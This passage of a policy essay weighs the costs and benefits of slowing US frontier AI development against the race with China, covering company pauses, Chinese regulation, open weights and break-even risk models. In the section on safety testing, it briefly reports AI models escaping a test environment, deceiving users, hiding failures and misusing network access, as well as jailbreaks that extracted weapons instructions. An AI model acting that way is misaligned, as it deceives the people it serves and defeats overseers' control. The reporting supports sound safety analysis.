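Companies have also slowed down while competitors kept going. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and early signs that the company's Astra model might be at the critical level for hacking. Under OpenAI's policy, a model at that level needs extra safeguards during development as well as before release.

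OpenAI also accepted a continuing increase of about 20% in its use of compute to run its new monitoring, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If this applied to all the company's work, the same chips would do only 83% as much. By Alexander's rule for converting compute into time, that would set OpenAI back by one to two months, compared with a few days for a 1% to 2% increase in training costs. A company that takes monitoring seriously may therefore lose more ground to careless competitors than the 1% to 2% estimate suggests.

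Competition did not prevent OpenAI's September pause, but it made the company less willing to keep pausing alone. That month Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a pause with its competitors (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). In November the company proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI could surpass human abilities, citing the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards (News, 2026, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*).

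Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. In a post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was defending the company's record, so his estimate is not independent evidence of how much lead it lost. Anthropic was able to wait partly because it was ahead, as the race models would predict.

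Tech Trenches is sceptical about Anthropic's later six-week training delay because only the company knows when it had planned to start. But Anthropic had told prospective investors in October about a delay of more than a month. A false statement to them would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that the company postponed something. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving models' capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller experiments continued, so Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of progress.

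### Company races and national races

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would still compete with each other for customers, staff and investment if every Chinese developer closed. Critics of a slowdown often attribute the pressure on these companies to China, but a rule binding all American developers could reduce the pressure they put on each other even if China did not slow down.

Suppose an American company is two months ahead of its closest American competitor and seven months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If it slows down alone, it can lose only two months before someone overtakes it. If a law slows all American developers equally, the American competitor can't use the slowdown to overtake it, and the closest developer that can is the Chinese one, seven months behind.

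If the law delays every American developer by three months and does not delay China, the national lead falls to four months. The American company still has twice as much time for caution as it had when it was competing with its American rival. It would have less time than before only if the law delayed it by more than five months.

A law would ease the race among domestic companies only if it limited how fast they could develop AI or set a level of safety they could not avoid. A rule that only made companies publish their plans would leave most of that race intact. Companies could also compete to find the weakest reading of a vague standard. A four-month national lead might worry the government even if it made the companies feel safer.

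Existing laws limit some of the changes companies can make to their safety practices. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework explaining how its practices meet requirements in California and the European Union. Its voluntary policy goes further, and OpenAI can weaken that voluntary part without breaking those laws if a competitor becomes careless. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. They can still change a plan if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, so the law makes corner-cutting easier to see but doesn't always prevent it.

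The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. This argument conveniently excuses their companies for continuing. But Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's response to its own pause both support it, since each company wants its competitors to follow the same standards before it accepts much more delay.

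### When a government feels behind

The benefit of a common rule would disappear if the government repealed it because the national lead had shrunk. In the example above, repealing the law after three months of delay would again leave the American company with a domestic competitor two months behind. China would be four months behind instead of seven, so the company would be under more pressure than before the law.

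The European Union is a possible example. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying rules for high-risk uses of AI by up to 16 months, as part of a plan to make European companies more competitive. Europe was well behind the United States and China, which probably contributed to the proposal. But the Commission also argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and the delayed rules covered uses such as hiring and credit rather than the training of frontier models.

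A government can also relax its rules while it is ahead. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. DeepSeek released its first major reasoning model that same day, so its success had not yet alarmed Washington. Trump presented deregulation as a way to keep America's lead.

When Kimi K3 appeared to reduce that lead in July 2026, Sacks used it to argue against regulation. But two months later the administration agreed the White House Accord with AI companies, and has since told them to hire outside auditors. The federal government had few binding rules to relax, and voters were pushing it towards more oversight before the midterms. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how Washington would treat a strict safety law if China were about to catch up.

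## What a Chinese lead would mean

If Chinese developers overtook American ones by a few months, China would probably gain most in hacking, where it could use a better model almost at once. Armies and factories take years to absorb new technology, so a short lead would change them much less. A lead of several years could shift the balance of military power, and a lead of months might do so if AI were improving itself very quickly. Testers have found Chinese models easier to misuse than American ones, but there is little evidence that they are harder to control.

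### The case for staying ahead

Anthropic's May 2026 paper on the competition with China describes two versions of 2028. In the better one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and democracies set the rules for AI. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, much as they are now, and China gains ground by using them faster in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic gives several reasons to fear China catching up or taking the lead:

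- Authoritarian rulers need many people to watch and punish the population, and AI could do much of that work. In Xinjiang the authorities already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications.
- The Chinese army is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic thinks a government could put a new model's military abilities into the field within weeks.
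- If China had built a model like Mythos Preview first, its hackers could have searched American infrastructure for flaws before anyone else had a comparable tool.
- The countries that build the most capable AI will shape the rules and standards for everyone's.
- A lead can compound, because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next model.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more dramatic case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that superintelligence would be like having billions of scientists and engineers, and could fit decades of military progress into a few years. A dictator who controlled it could replace soldiers and police with obedient robots, which would remove the risk of a coup or uprising, so the regime might last for ever. Aschenbrenner soon started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, according to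 Transformer, so he has a financial interest in the build-out he recommended.

### From a better model to military power

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. That would require AI to make military progress, including the testing and manufacture of weapons, about seven to 30 times faster. A six-month lead would then equal three to 15 years of progress at the usual pace, rather than about six months.

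Critics doubt that a better model would lead directly to better weapons. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that someone must still find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and organise the military units. He wants anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to say which ability China would have, whether it works outside a test, and whether America could counter it.

China's strength in manufacturing makes this objection less reassuring. China employs about 105 million manufacturing workers, compared with 13 million in the United States (Burrows, 2026, *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*). If factories matter as much as models, China could make more military use of a lead than the United States could.

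The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) calls a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless" because armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Anthropic's estimate of weeks is more plausible for a software update to drones already in service than for a new weapon or a new way of fighting. But if adoption is the slow step, China could gain a military advantage while its models were still behind. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted in the article, thinks that once models are good enough, speed of deployment and access to operational data matter more than model quality.

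Hacking needs much less new equipment. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* describes a scenario in which China uses a big lead to break into American banks and erase people's savings. The United States might be unable to hack back, because China's better AI would also defend its networks, and a nuclear threat would not be credible. Washington could still respond with sanctions or conventional force, but these would not restore the lost records.

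The same ability also helps defenders. The makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025. The danger is therefore greatest after an attacker gets a new model and before its targets have fixed their flaws. The United States has had such models since early 2026, and Chinese networks have not visibly collapsed, though successful spying would be hard to detect. China's state security minister has nevertheless warned that Mythos and a similar OpenAI model could seriously threaten the country's infrastructure, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

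Nuclear weapons make military domination harder. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could disable China's nuclear arsenal, because many of the systems are not connected to networks a hacker could reach. This addresses only part of Aschenbrenner's argument, since he also imagines sensors that find submarines and tiny drones that sabotage missiles. But a country would need time to build and place huge numbers of these drones, and its rival might notice.

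### Repression and standards

Repression inside China depends much more on how good Chinese AI is than on whether American AI is better. A model good enough to read every citizen's messages would be just as useful to the police even if an American company had released a stronger one six months earlier. An American lead therefore would not prevent the robot police that Aschenbrenner fears, though keeping advanced chips from China might delay them.

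A large American lead could give Washington bargaining power over how China uses AI. But in the deal Aschenbrenner proposes, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs in return for limits on the spread of dangerous AI. Such a deal would protect other countries but leave the Chinese government free to use AI against its own citizens.

A country can set standards without having the best model. China has already led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to the regulator quoted in Global Times' *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*. Developers around the world also build on Chinese models because they are cheap and can be downloaded. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that about 70% of the modified models on the platform Hugging Face start from a Chinese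 one.

Burrows goes further and argues that using AI widely matters more than having the best model. China already uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction. For most work in factories, hospitals and banks, a model close to the frontier is good enough. But robots and automated ports are weak evidence about the use of frontier models, and Qian warns that foreigners often mistake Chinese plans for achievements. For example, Beijing aims for 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, but it is unclear what counts as adoption, according to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*.

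If Burrows is right, a slowdown in training new models would hurt the United States less than a shortage of data centres to run existing ones. Safety rules might even help by speeding adoption, because people who distrust AI are slow to use it. Anthropic accepts that adoption matters but ranks model ability first, arguing that better models attract more users and produce the largest military changes.

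### A brief lead and a lasting one

How long a Chinese lead lasted would depend partly on how China got it. Suppose American developers had a seven-month lead and stopped for a year. If Chinese progress did not depend on American progress, they would end up five months behind. But they would still have several times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, and they could learn from Chinese models. If they then progressed 1.5 times as fast as the Chinese, they would catch up in ten months.

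Anthropic's argument that leads compound partly supports this optimism, because the compounding depends on compute, and the United States has far more compute than China. China would be more likely to keep its lead if years of blocked data centres had eroded the American advantage, or if China had learned to make enough advanced chips itself.

Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips, which require enormous investment and manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. A Dutch company makes those machines and is not allowed to sell them to China, so chipmaking is currently an obstacle to a lasting Chinese lead.

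China's other supposed advantages would probably not make up for a lack of chips within a few years. Its abundant electricity is of limited use without chips. China is also not drawing most of its leading researchers home. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to Qian.

The United States might not catch up if China took the lead just as AI began to improve itself very quickly. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could then go from matching people to far surpassing them in a few months. American developers could run more copies of an AI researcher than Chinese developers, but each copy would be weaker. Nobody knows which side would make faster progress, so even a five-month Chinese lead would be a serious risk.

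### The dangers of trying to win

Preparing to win can also make war more likely. Arbel and Tokson warn that each country's investment looks like a threat to the other, which then invests more. A country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack while it still could. According to a 2025 FP Analytics report that Bauschard cites, China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to a lasting advantage.

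Aschenbrenner also expects strong incentives to strike first. He proposes that the United States build a lead so large that China sees it cannot win and accepts a deal. While the United States was building that lead, China could still hope to stop it by attacking. The same danger would arise if China were ahead, with American leaders deciding whether to attack.

Bauschard also finds it inconsistent that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but expects China's AI to obey the Chinese government. Amodei's argument covers both the case where China loses control of its AI and the case where it doesn't. He writes that Chinese projects would take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid and that, "even if they avoid those risks", China could dominate democracies militarily. The objection applies better to politicians who worry only about who wins, since a winner that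 lost control of its AI would gain nothing.

Technology companies have used the fear of China to oppose rules that have little to do with frontier AI. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Twelve former security officials made a similar argument against competition bills in 2021, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations linked to or funded by big technology companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of those companies, points out that China was itself enforcing competition law more strictly against Alibaba and Tencent at the time and had been adding data-protection rules.

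These cases refute the claim that only the United States restrains its technology companies. They do not show that slower frontier AI development would be harmless, because competition and privacy laws affect the training of frontier models only indirectly.

### What China wants from AI

Chinese policymakers seem more interested in using AI across the economy than in reaching superintelligence first. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April that they are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most mental work. National plans focus on manufacturing, health care, research and government services. Robots are another priority, and factories made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).

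The spending figures fit this account. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But Chan attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and capital, and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building general intelligence. The government might become more ambitious if it had more chips, or if an American slowdown gave China a chance to take the lead.

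An American slowdown would be less risky if China's ambitions were limited, but wide use of AI creates other safety problems. A country that puts AI agents into factories, vehicles and hospitals sooner will also suffer sooner from their mistakes.

### Chinese rules on AI

China has more binding national rules on AI than the United States, but they mostly concern what AI products do to users and to public order. None of the mandatory duties depends on how capable a model is, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. A September 2026 government framework warns of models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or acquire resources without permission, but developers don't have to follow it.

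The rules for agents come closest to dealing with loss of control. According to The Standard, a policy issued in May names loss of control as a risk and tells developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, says it would be the world's first.

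On 3 November China's state planning agency said it was speeding up legislation to cover AI from development to use. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, said developers must disclose safety risks, incidents and security flaws, Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* reports. Companies would get a transition period and room to experiment under supervision. Chinese officials had already promised in May and July to speed up AI legislation, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) and 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. The November announcement is therefore better evidence of Beijing's concerns than of when developers will face new duties.

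Some of the rules also serve political control. Draft data rules published in late November would bar AI companies from generating content that endangers national security or conflicts with "mainstream values", according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026). A company can work hard to meet such a requirement without making its model less likely to deceive its developers.

The writer Richard Hanania asks why the Chinese government, which is so quick to censor entertainment, is not already slowing AI. One reason is that Chinese officials generally regard AI as powerful but governable, and they want the economic growth. If AI came to frighten them, they could probably stop a Chinese project faster than Washington could stop an American one. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind, but she expects the government would keep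 what happened to itself, as it did with COVID-19.

### Published tests and safety research

Chinese developers publish few safety results. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found model-specific safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those had results published by launch. None of the major companies had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of hacking, biological and loss-of-control risks.

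Companies may test their models and keep the results private, so these figures measure only disclosure. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis counted different sizes and versions of a model separately and did not apply a main model's result to its variants. This lowers the percentage. There was no matching count for American developers, whose safety reports are sometimes late or missing.

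Direct tests give better evidence that Chinese models are poorly protected against misuse. CAISI found that a 2025 DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. In December 2025 Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reported that a simple method, which OpenAI had blocked long before, got DeepSeek and Alibaba models to give instructions for making drugs, explosives and biological weapons. An independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer dangerous requests than American frontier models did.

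The evidence on loss of control does not clearly favour either country. Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a British government test environment in August, and other Chinese models have deceived users and hidden failures in experiments. But OpenAI's models made the most serious known escape. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* found that Chinese technical papers describe agents misusing network access and crashing internal systems, but none reports an attack on an outsider.

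A similar incident in China might stay secret. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious security incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law does not generally require public disclosure either, though OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several incidents voluntarily. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has taken down its public list of security flaws found by its model and says it will report new findings through state databases.

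Chinese safety research is growing but has little independent funding. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* attributes this mainly to charity rules that put philanthropy under Communist Party leadership and make independent organisations hard to fund. Many researchers who care about AI risk have to find other jobs. According to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (2025), China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes mainly represented the country abroad and did not appear set up to test frontier models.

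Chinese developers also have fewer people and chips to devote to safety. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and using chips for safety research leaves it fewer for catching up. A Chinese developer in the lead would therefore probably know less about safety than an American one at the same level of AI ability, unless it could copy American methods. An American developer that had cut safety work to stay ahead might not do much better.

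### Open weights

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. The Chinese government intends to keep encouraging open models until at least 2030, according to Báo Mới.

An American lead currently gives defenders a head start. Anthropic let selected partners use Mythos Preview to fix their software months before anyone expected a Chinese model of similar ability. If a Chinese company had built it first and released the weights, attackers and defenders would have got it on the same day. The head start may already be shrinking. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on one test of finding security flaws, slightly above the 83.8% reported for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, though Noahpinion cautions that this is only one measure.

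Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used an earlier Z.ai model to investigate the July attack because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work.

Open weights also weaken the claim that a Chinese lead would let China dominate other countries. American companies and the US military could download the leading model, and China would keep only the advantage of using it better. To hold a lasting advantage in models, Chinese developers would have to stop releasing their best ones. Anthropic thinks they have begun to do so, while 80,000 Hours reports that most still publish them. Keeping their best models private would make misuse by outsiders less likely, but it would also give the Chinese government more abilities that nobody else could examine or copy.

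## What the time gained by slowing is worth

A slowdown is worthwhile if researchers use the extra time to make powerful AI much safer and no rival overtakes the United States in the meantime. Nobody has measured how much safer a year of work would make AI, and plausible guesses lead to opposite conclusions about whether to slow down. The benefit also depends on the kind of slowdown, because limits on the most capable models can leave safety researchers free to work, whereas a data-centre ban takes compute away from them too.

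### What extra time could buy

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023. Models could not yet act as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study and try to correct. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

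Developers could also use the time to protect their models from theft. American companies are far from able to keep out a foreign government's hackers, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. If they race to build a very powerful model, China might steal it soon afterwards. Developing capabilities more slowly while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

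Governments need time as well. The United States and the Soviet Union took decades to develop ways of managing the risk of nuclear war, and Rendall and colleagues point out that nothing similar exists for AI more advanced than people. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments, rather than any one company, should decide the pace of AI. They would need more than a few weeks to do that. Most of the SAFE AI Act, for example, would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.

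The time available depends on who agrees to slow down. Greenblatt (2025) estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* that a leading company could spend two to nine months of its own lead on safety. Action by the US government could provide one to three years, and strong international cooperation about ten.

Experts expect AI to be more dangerous if it advances quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert attributed 67% of global catastrophic risk to AI in a world of rapid progress and about 30% in a world of slow progress. If the other dangers were equally large in both worlds, AI would be nearly five times as dangerous in the faster one. But part of the difference may be because slower progress would postpone the danger beyond the period the experts considered.

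### What delay costs

If AI will cure diseases, delaying it means that some people will die before the cures arrive. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the population. If powerful AI prevented all of those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to as many deaths, on average, as a 0.75% risk of human extinction. The actual number would probably be lower, because new treatments need trials and take time to reach most patients.

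Delay also postpones economic growth, but governments already accept large economic losses to save lives. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person. A delay that lowered everyone's risk of death by one percentage point would be worth more than a year's output.

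A pause leaves people exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, such as its use by hackers, that better AI might help reduce. AI capabilities may also jump suddenly when the pause ends, because companies can keep buying chips while training is paused. The AI Futures Project describes this unused compute as "dry tinder".

In Gan's model of three companies, the race lasts 18 months at full speed, and growth in compute during a pause could cancel out much of the delay. If the companies stop capability research for a year at the start while their compute keeps doubling every six months, they restart with four times as much compute, which in the model doubles the speed of research. The remaining work then takes about 11 months instead of 18, so a 12-month pause delays the end by only about five months. Researchers still gain a year of safety work before the restart, but AI then makes the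 second, more dangerous half of its progress in about two months rather than three.

### From 75% to 40%

The AI Futures Project also estimates what slowing down might achieve, in the worked example from which Gan took the figures of 18 months and 75%. In this example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly. A system of safety cases lowers this to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China.

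Under this system, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much risk each company's plans would create over a set period. The government would combine their estimates and require every company to stay below a limit. A company could comply by slowing down, but it could also withdraw a model that misbehaved, pay for closer monitoring or choose a design that is easier to inspect. The fall of 35 percentage points therefore includes the effects of both better precautions and more time.

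The forecasters chose these numbers by judgement, "for the sake of example" and without experimental evidence, and are very unsure how fast AI will advance or how hard alignment will be. Gan treats a starting risk of 75% as the top of a range and also tries 25%, which the same system would lower to 10%. The benefit is then 15 percentage points instead of 35.

The example also shows why a limit on monthly risk needs a limit on time. The AI Futures Project calculates that a total risk of 40% means an average of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. At 1% each, the total is 42% after 18 months but 60% after 30. To keep the total at 40% over 30 months, each company's average would have to be below 0.6% a month.

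Companies would have a strong incentive to convince assessors that their models were safe, and a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. Even if everyone behaved well, a 40% chance of losing control would be extraordinarily high. Anyone who believes these numbers has good reason to support a slowdown, but also to want much more than a slowdown in one country.

### When waiting is worth it

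Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Waiting may make the surgery safer, but the patient could die in the meantime. He considers only people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. In the simplest version of his model, building superintelligence at once increases life expectancy compared with never building it, as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%.

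That comparison leaves out the option of waiting for safer AI. When Bostrom adds it, the best wait in years is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe if AI arrives now, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly risk of dying is *m*₀ (1/40) without superintelligence and *m*₁ (1/1,400) with it. If the term in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting brings no net benefit.

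Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 20% of its current level every year, which makes *r* about 0.22. The formula gives a wait of 7.3 years, by which time the risk is just under 10%. After that, another year of safety work would save fewer years of life than people would lose by waiting.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
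|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Most of these waits are longer than the one to three years that Greenblatt thinks the US government could secure. If Bostrom's assumptions are roughly right and the risk is high, competition would end the delay before the harm from postponing medical advances justified ending it.

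The pace of safety work will probably vary. Bostrom expects the fastest progress in the weeks and months after developers build a very powerful system, because they can then test the system itself and use it to help with the research. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and pausing before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. Tests could determine how long the pause lasts, if developers are willing to act on the results.

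His model has no rival that keeps racing. If there is one, a late pause could let it catch up just when AI is most dangerous, which is why Gan found that a country slowing down alone may do better to pause early. The AI Futures Project also thinks the later stages matter most, but warns against relying on a late slowdown, because the government might change its mind or people might still be arguing about whether AI had reached the critical point when it had already passed that point.

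Bostrom's focus on living people makes haste look better than it would if he also counted the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing. He acknowledges in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a full judgement would have to consider other perspectives. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Among living people, those who are old or seriously ill have more to gain from early AI than healthy young people, who have more time to wait.

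In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk would be acceptable in return for greater wealth. He assumes that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | If AI also doubles life expectancy |
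|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, even unlimited wealth would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because people who are already rich gain little from more consumption. Longer lives would raise it much more. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, so anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table suggests.

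These limits apply to a choice between using AI and never using it. Jones notes that delaying may be best for as long as safety work can still lower the risk. A 3% risk might therefore be acceptable if the alternative is never using AI, but not worth taking today if another year of work would reduce it to 1%.

### A break-even calculation

A simple test brings the rival back in. Suppose a delay lowers the risk of losing control of AI by *a* percentage points and raises the chance that China builds the most powerful AI first by *b* points. Let *h* be how much worse a Chinese victory would be than an American one, on a scale where losing control counts as 1. Delay then pays if:

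*a* > *b* × *h*

The numbers below are invented, but they represent two views that people in this dispute might hold.

| | Supporter of delay | Opponent of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss-of-control risk (*a*) | 12 points | 2 points |
| Rise in the chance that China is first (*b*) | 10 points | 20 points |
| Harm of China being first (*h*) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Cost of delay (*b* × *h*) | 3 points | 10 points |
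| Result | Delay pays | Delay does not pay |

The supporter and the opponent disagree about all three numbers, but only their disagreement about how much safety work could achieve in the extra time decides the result. If the supporter fully accepted the opponent's view of China, delay would still be worthwhile, because it would lower the risk by 12 points, more than the 10-point loss it would cause. If the opponent accepted the supporter's view of China, the loss would be only 3 points, but delay would still not be worthwhile because it would lower the risk by just 2.

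More extreme views about China can change this. If a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control, *h* is 1, and a 20-point rise in the chance of one outweighs the supporter's 12-point benefit. That rise would also outweigh the 15 points in Gan's lower-risk case, but not the 35 points in the AI Futures Project's example.

The length of the delay affects both sides of the test. With a seven-month lead, a delay of a few weeks should barely raise *b*, so it could be worthwhile even if it made AI only slightly safer. A delay longer than the lead could raise *b* sharply. The value of *h* also depends on how long China would stay ahead and what it could do in that time.

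The benefit *a* has to be the fall in total risk, including the risk from Chinese AI. Suppose delay makes American AI safer but also makes China 20 percentage points more likely to be first, and a Chinese project is 30 points more likely to lose control than an American one. That cuts the supporter's benefit by 6 points, from 12 to 6. The medical and economic losses from waiting also count against delay. If losing control meant extinction, the deaths in Bostrom's figures would offset 0.75 points of the benefit for each year of delay.

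### Which kind of slowdown?

Data-centre moratoria are a poor way to gain time for safety. Testing rules have little downside but may not gain much time. Deliberate pacing and a full pause could gain more, but with a greater risk to America's lead over China.

| Kind of slowdown | Targets dangerous capabilities? | Spares safety research? | Binds all American rivals? | Keeps the lead over China? | Easy to reverse? |
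|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium | No | No | Only if national, and unevenly | Probably, if short and local | No, because construction takes years |
| Testing rules | Yes, if the tests are good | Yes | Yes, if required by law | Yes, unless approval takes months | Yes |
| Pacing by the leading companies | Yes | Yes | Only with a law or an agreement | Yes, if modest or short | Yes |
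| Full pause on frontier development | Yes, along with useful ones | Not easily | Yes, if required by law | Only for a limited time | In law, but with the risk of a sudden jump |

Data-centre moratoria reduce the compute available for everything, including medical research and work on alignment. A large centre takes about two years to build, so the effect comes long after the decision, whatever AI can do by then. Moratoria also hurt companies that need new sites more than those that already have plenty. Their one advantage over a pause on training is that they limit the build-up of unused chips.

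Testing rules can focus on abilities such as hacking, but a weak rule may not stop a dangerous release. In the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, the government's evaluator could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluator missed a deadline. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) nevertheless think some policies can reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. They recommend avoiding heavy regulation for now while the government builds the ability to regulate well later. Testers and inspectors would then be ready if the evidence began to justify a real slowdown.

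The AI Futures Project suggests one form of pacing, in which each company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Companies would also have to publish most of their safety research. This would discourage them from disguising capability research as safety research, because their competitors could use the results.

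A fixed limit on compute gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak, when extra time is worth less. Another proposal would bar companies from using models less than nine months old to help with AI research. This would work like Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, but with a wait several times as long.

A leading company can also use its lead to work on safety. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But the leading American companies are too closely matched for any of them to wait long unless a law slows them all.

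A full pause would be simple to enforce if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers. The AI Futures Project proposes such a pause only as a stopgap, partly because it is hard to allow safety research without also allowing capability research. It estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States stopped, so a longer pause would require China to stop too.

Bostrom lists several ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. A temporary ban could become permanent and deprive people of AI's benefits. These dangers are speculative, but a fixed end date and clear conditions for restarting would reduce some of them.

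### Preventing an overreaction

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that modest safety rules could protect the AI industry from much harsher ones. Governments tend to overreact after a catastrophe, and he compares the possible effect on AI to the effect of the 11 September 2001 attacks on aviation. He thinks safety rules would probably be worth it if they halved the chance of a near-term catastrophe and added 1% to the cost of training.

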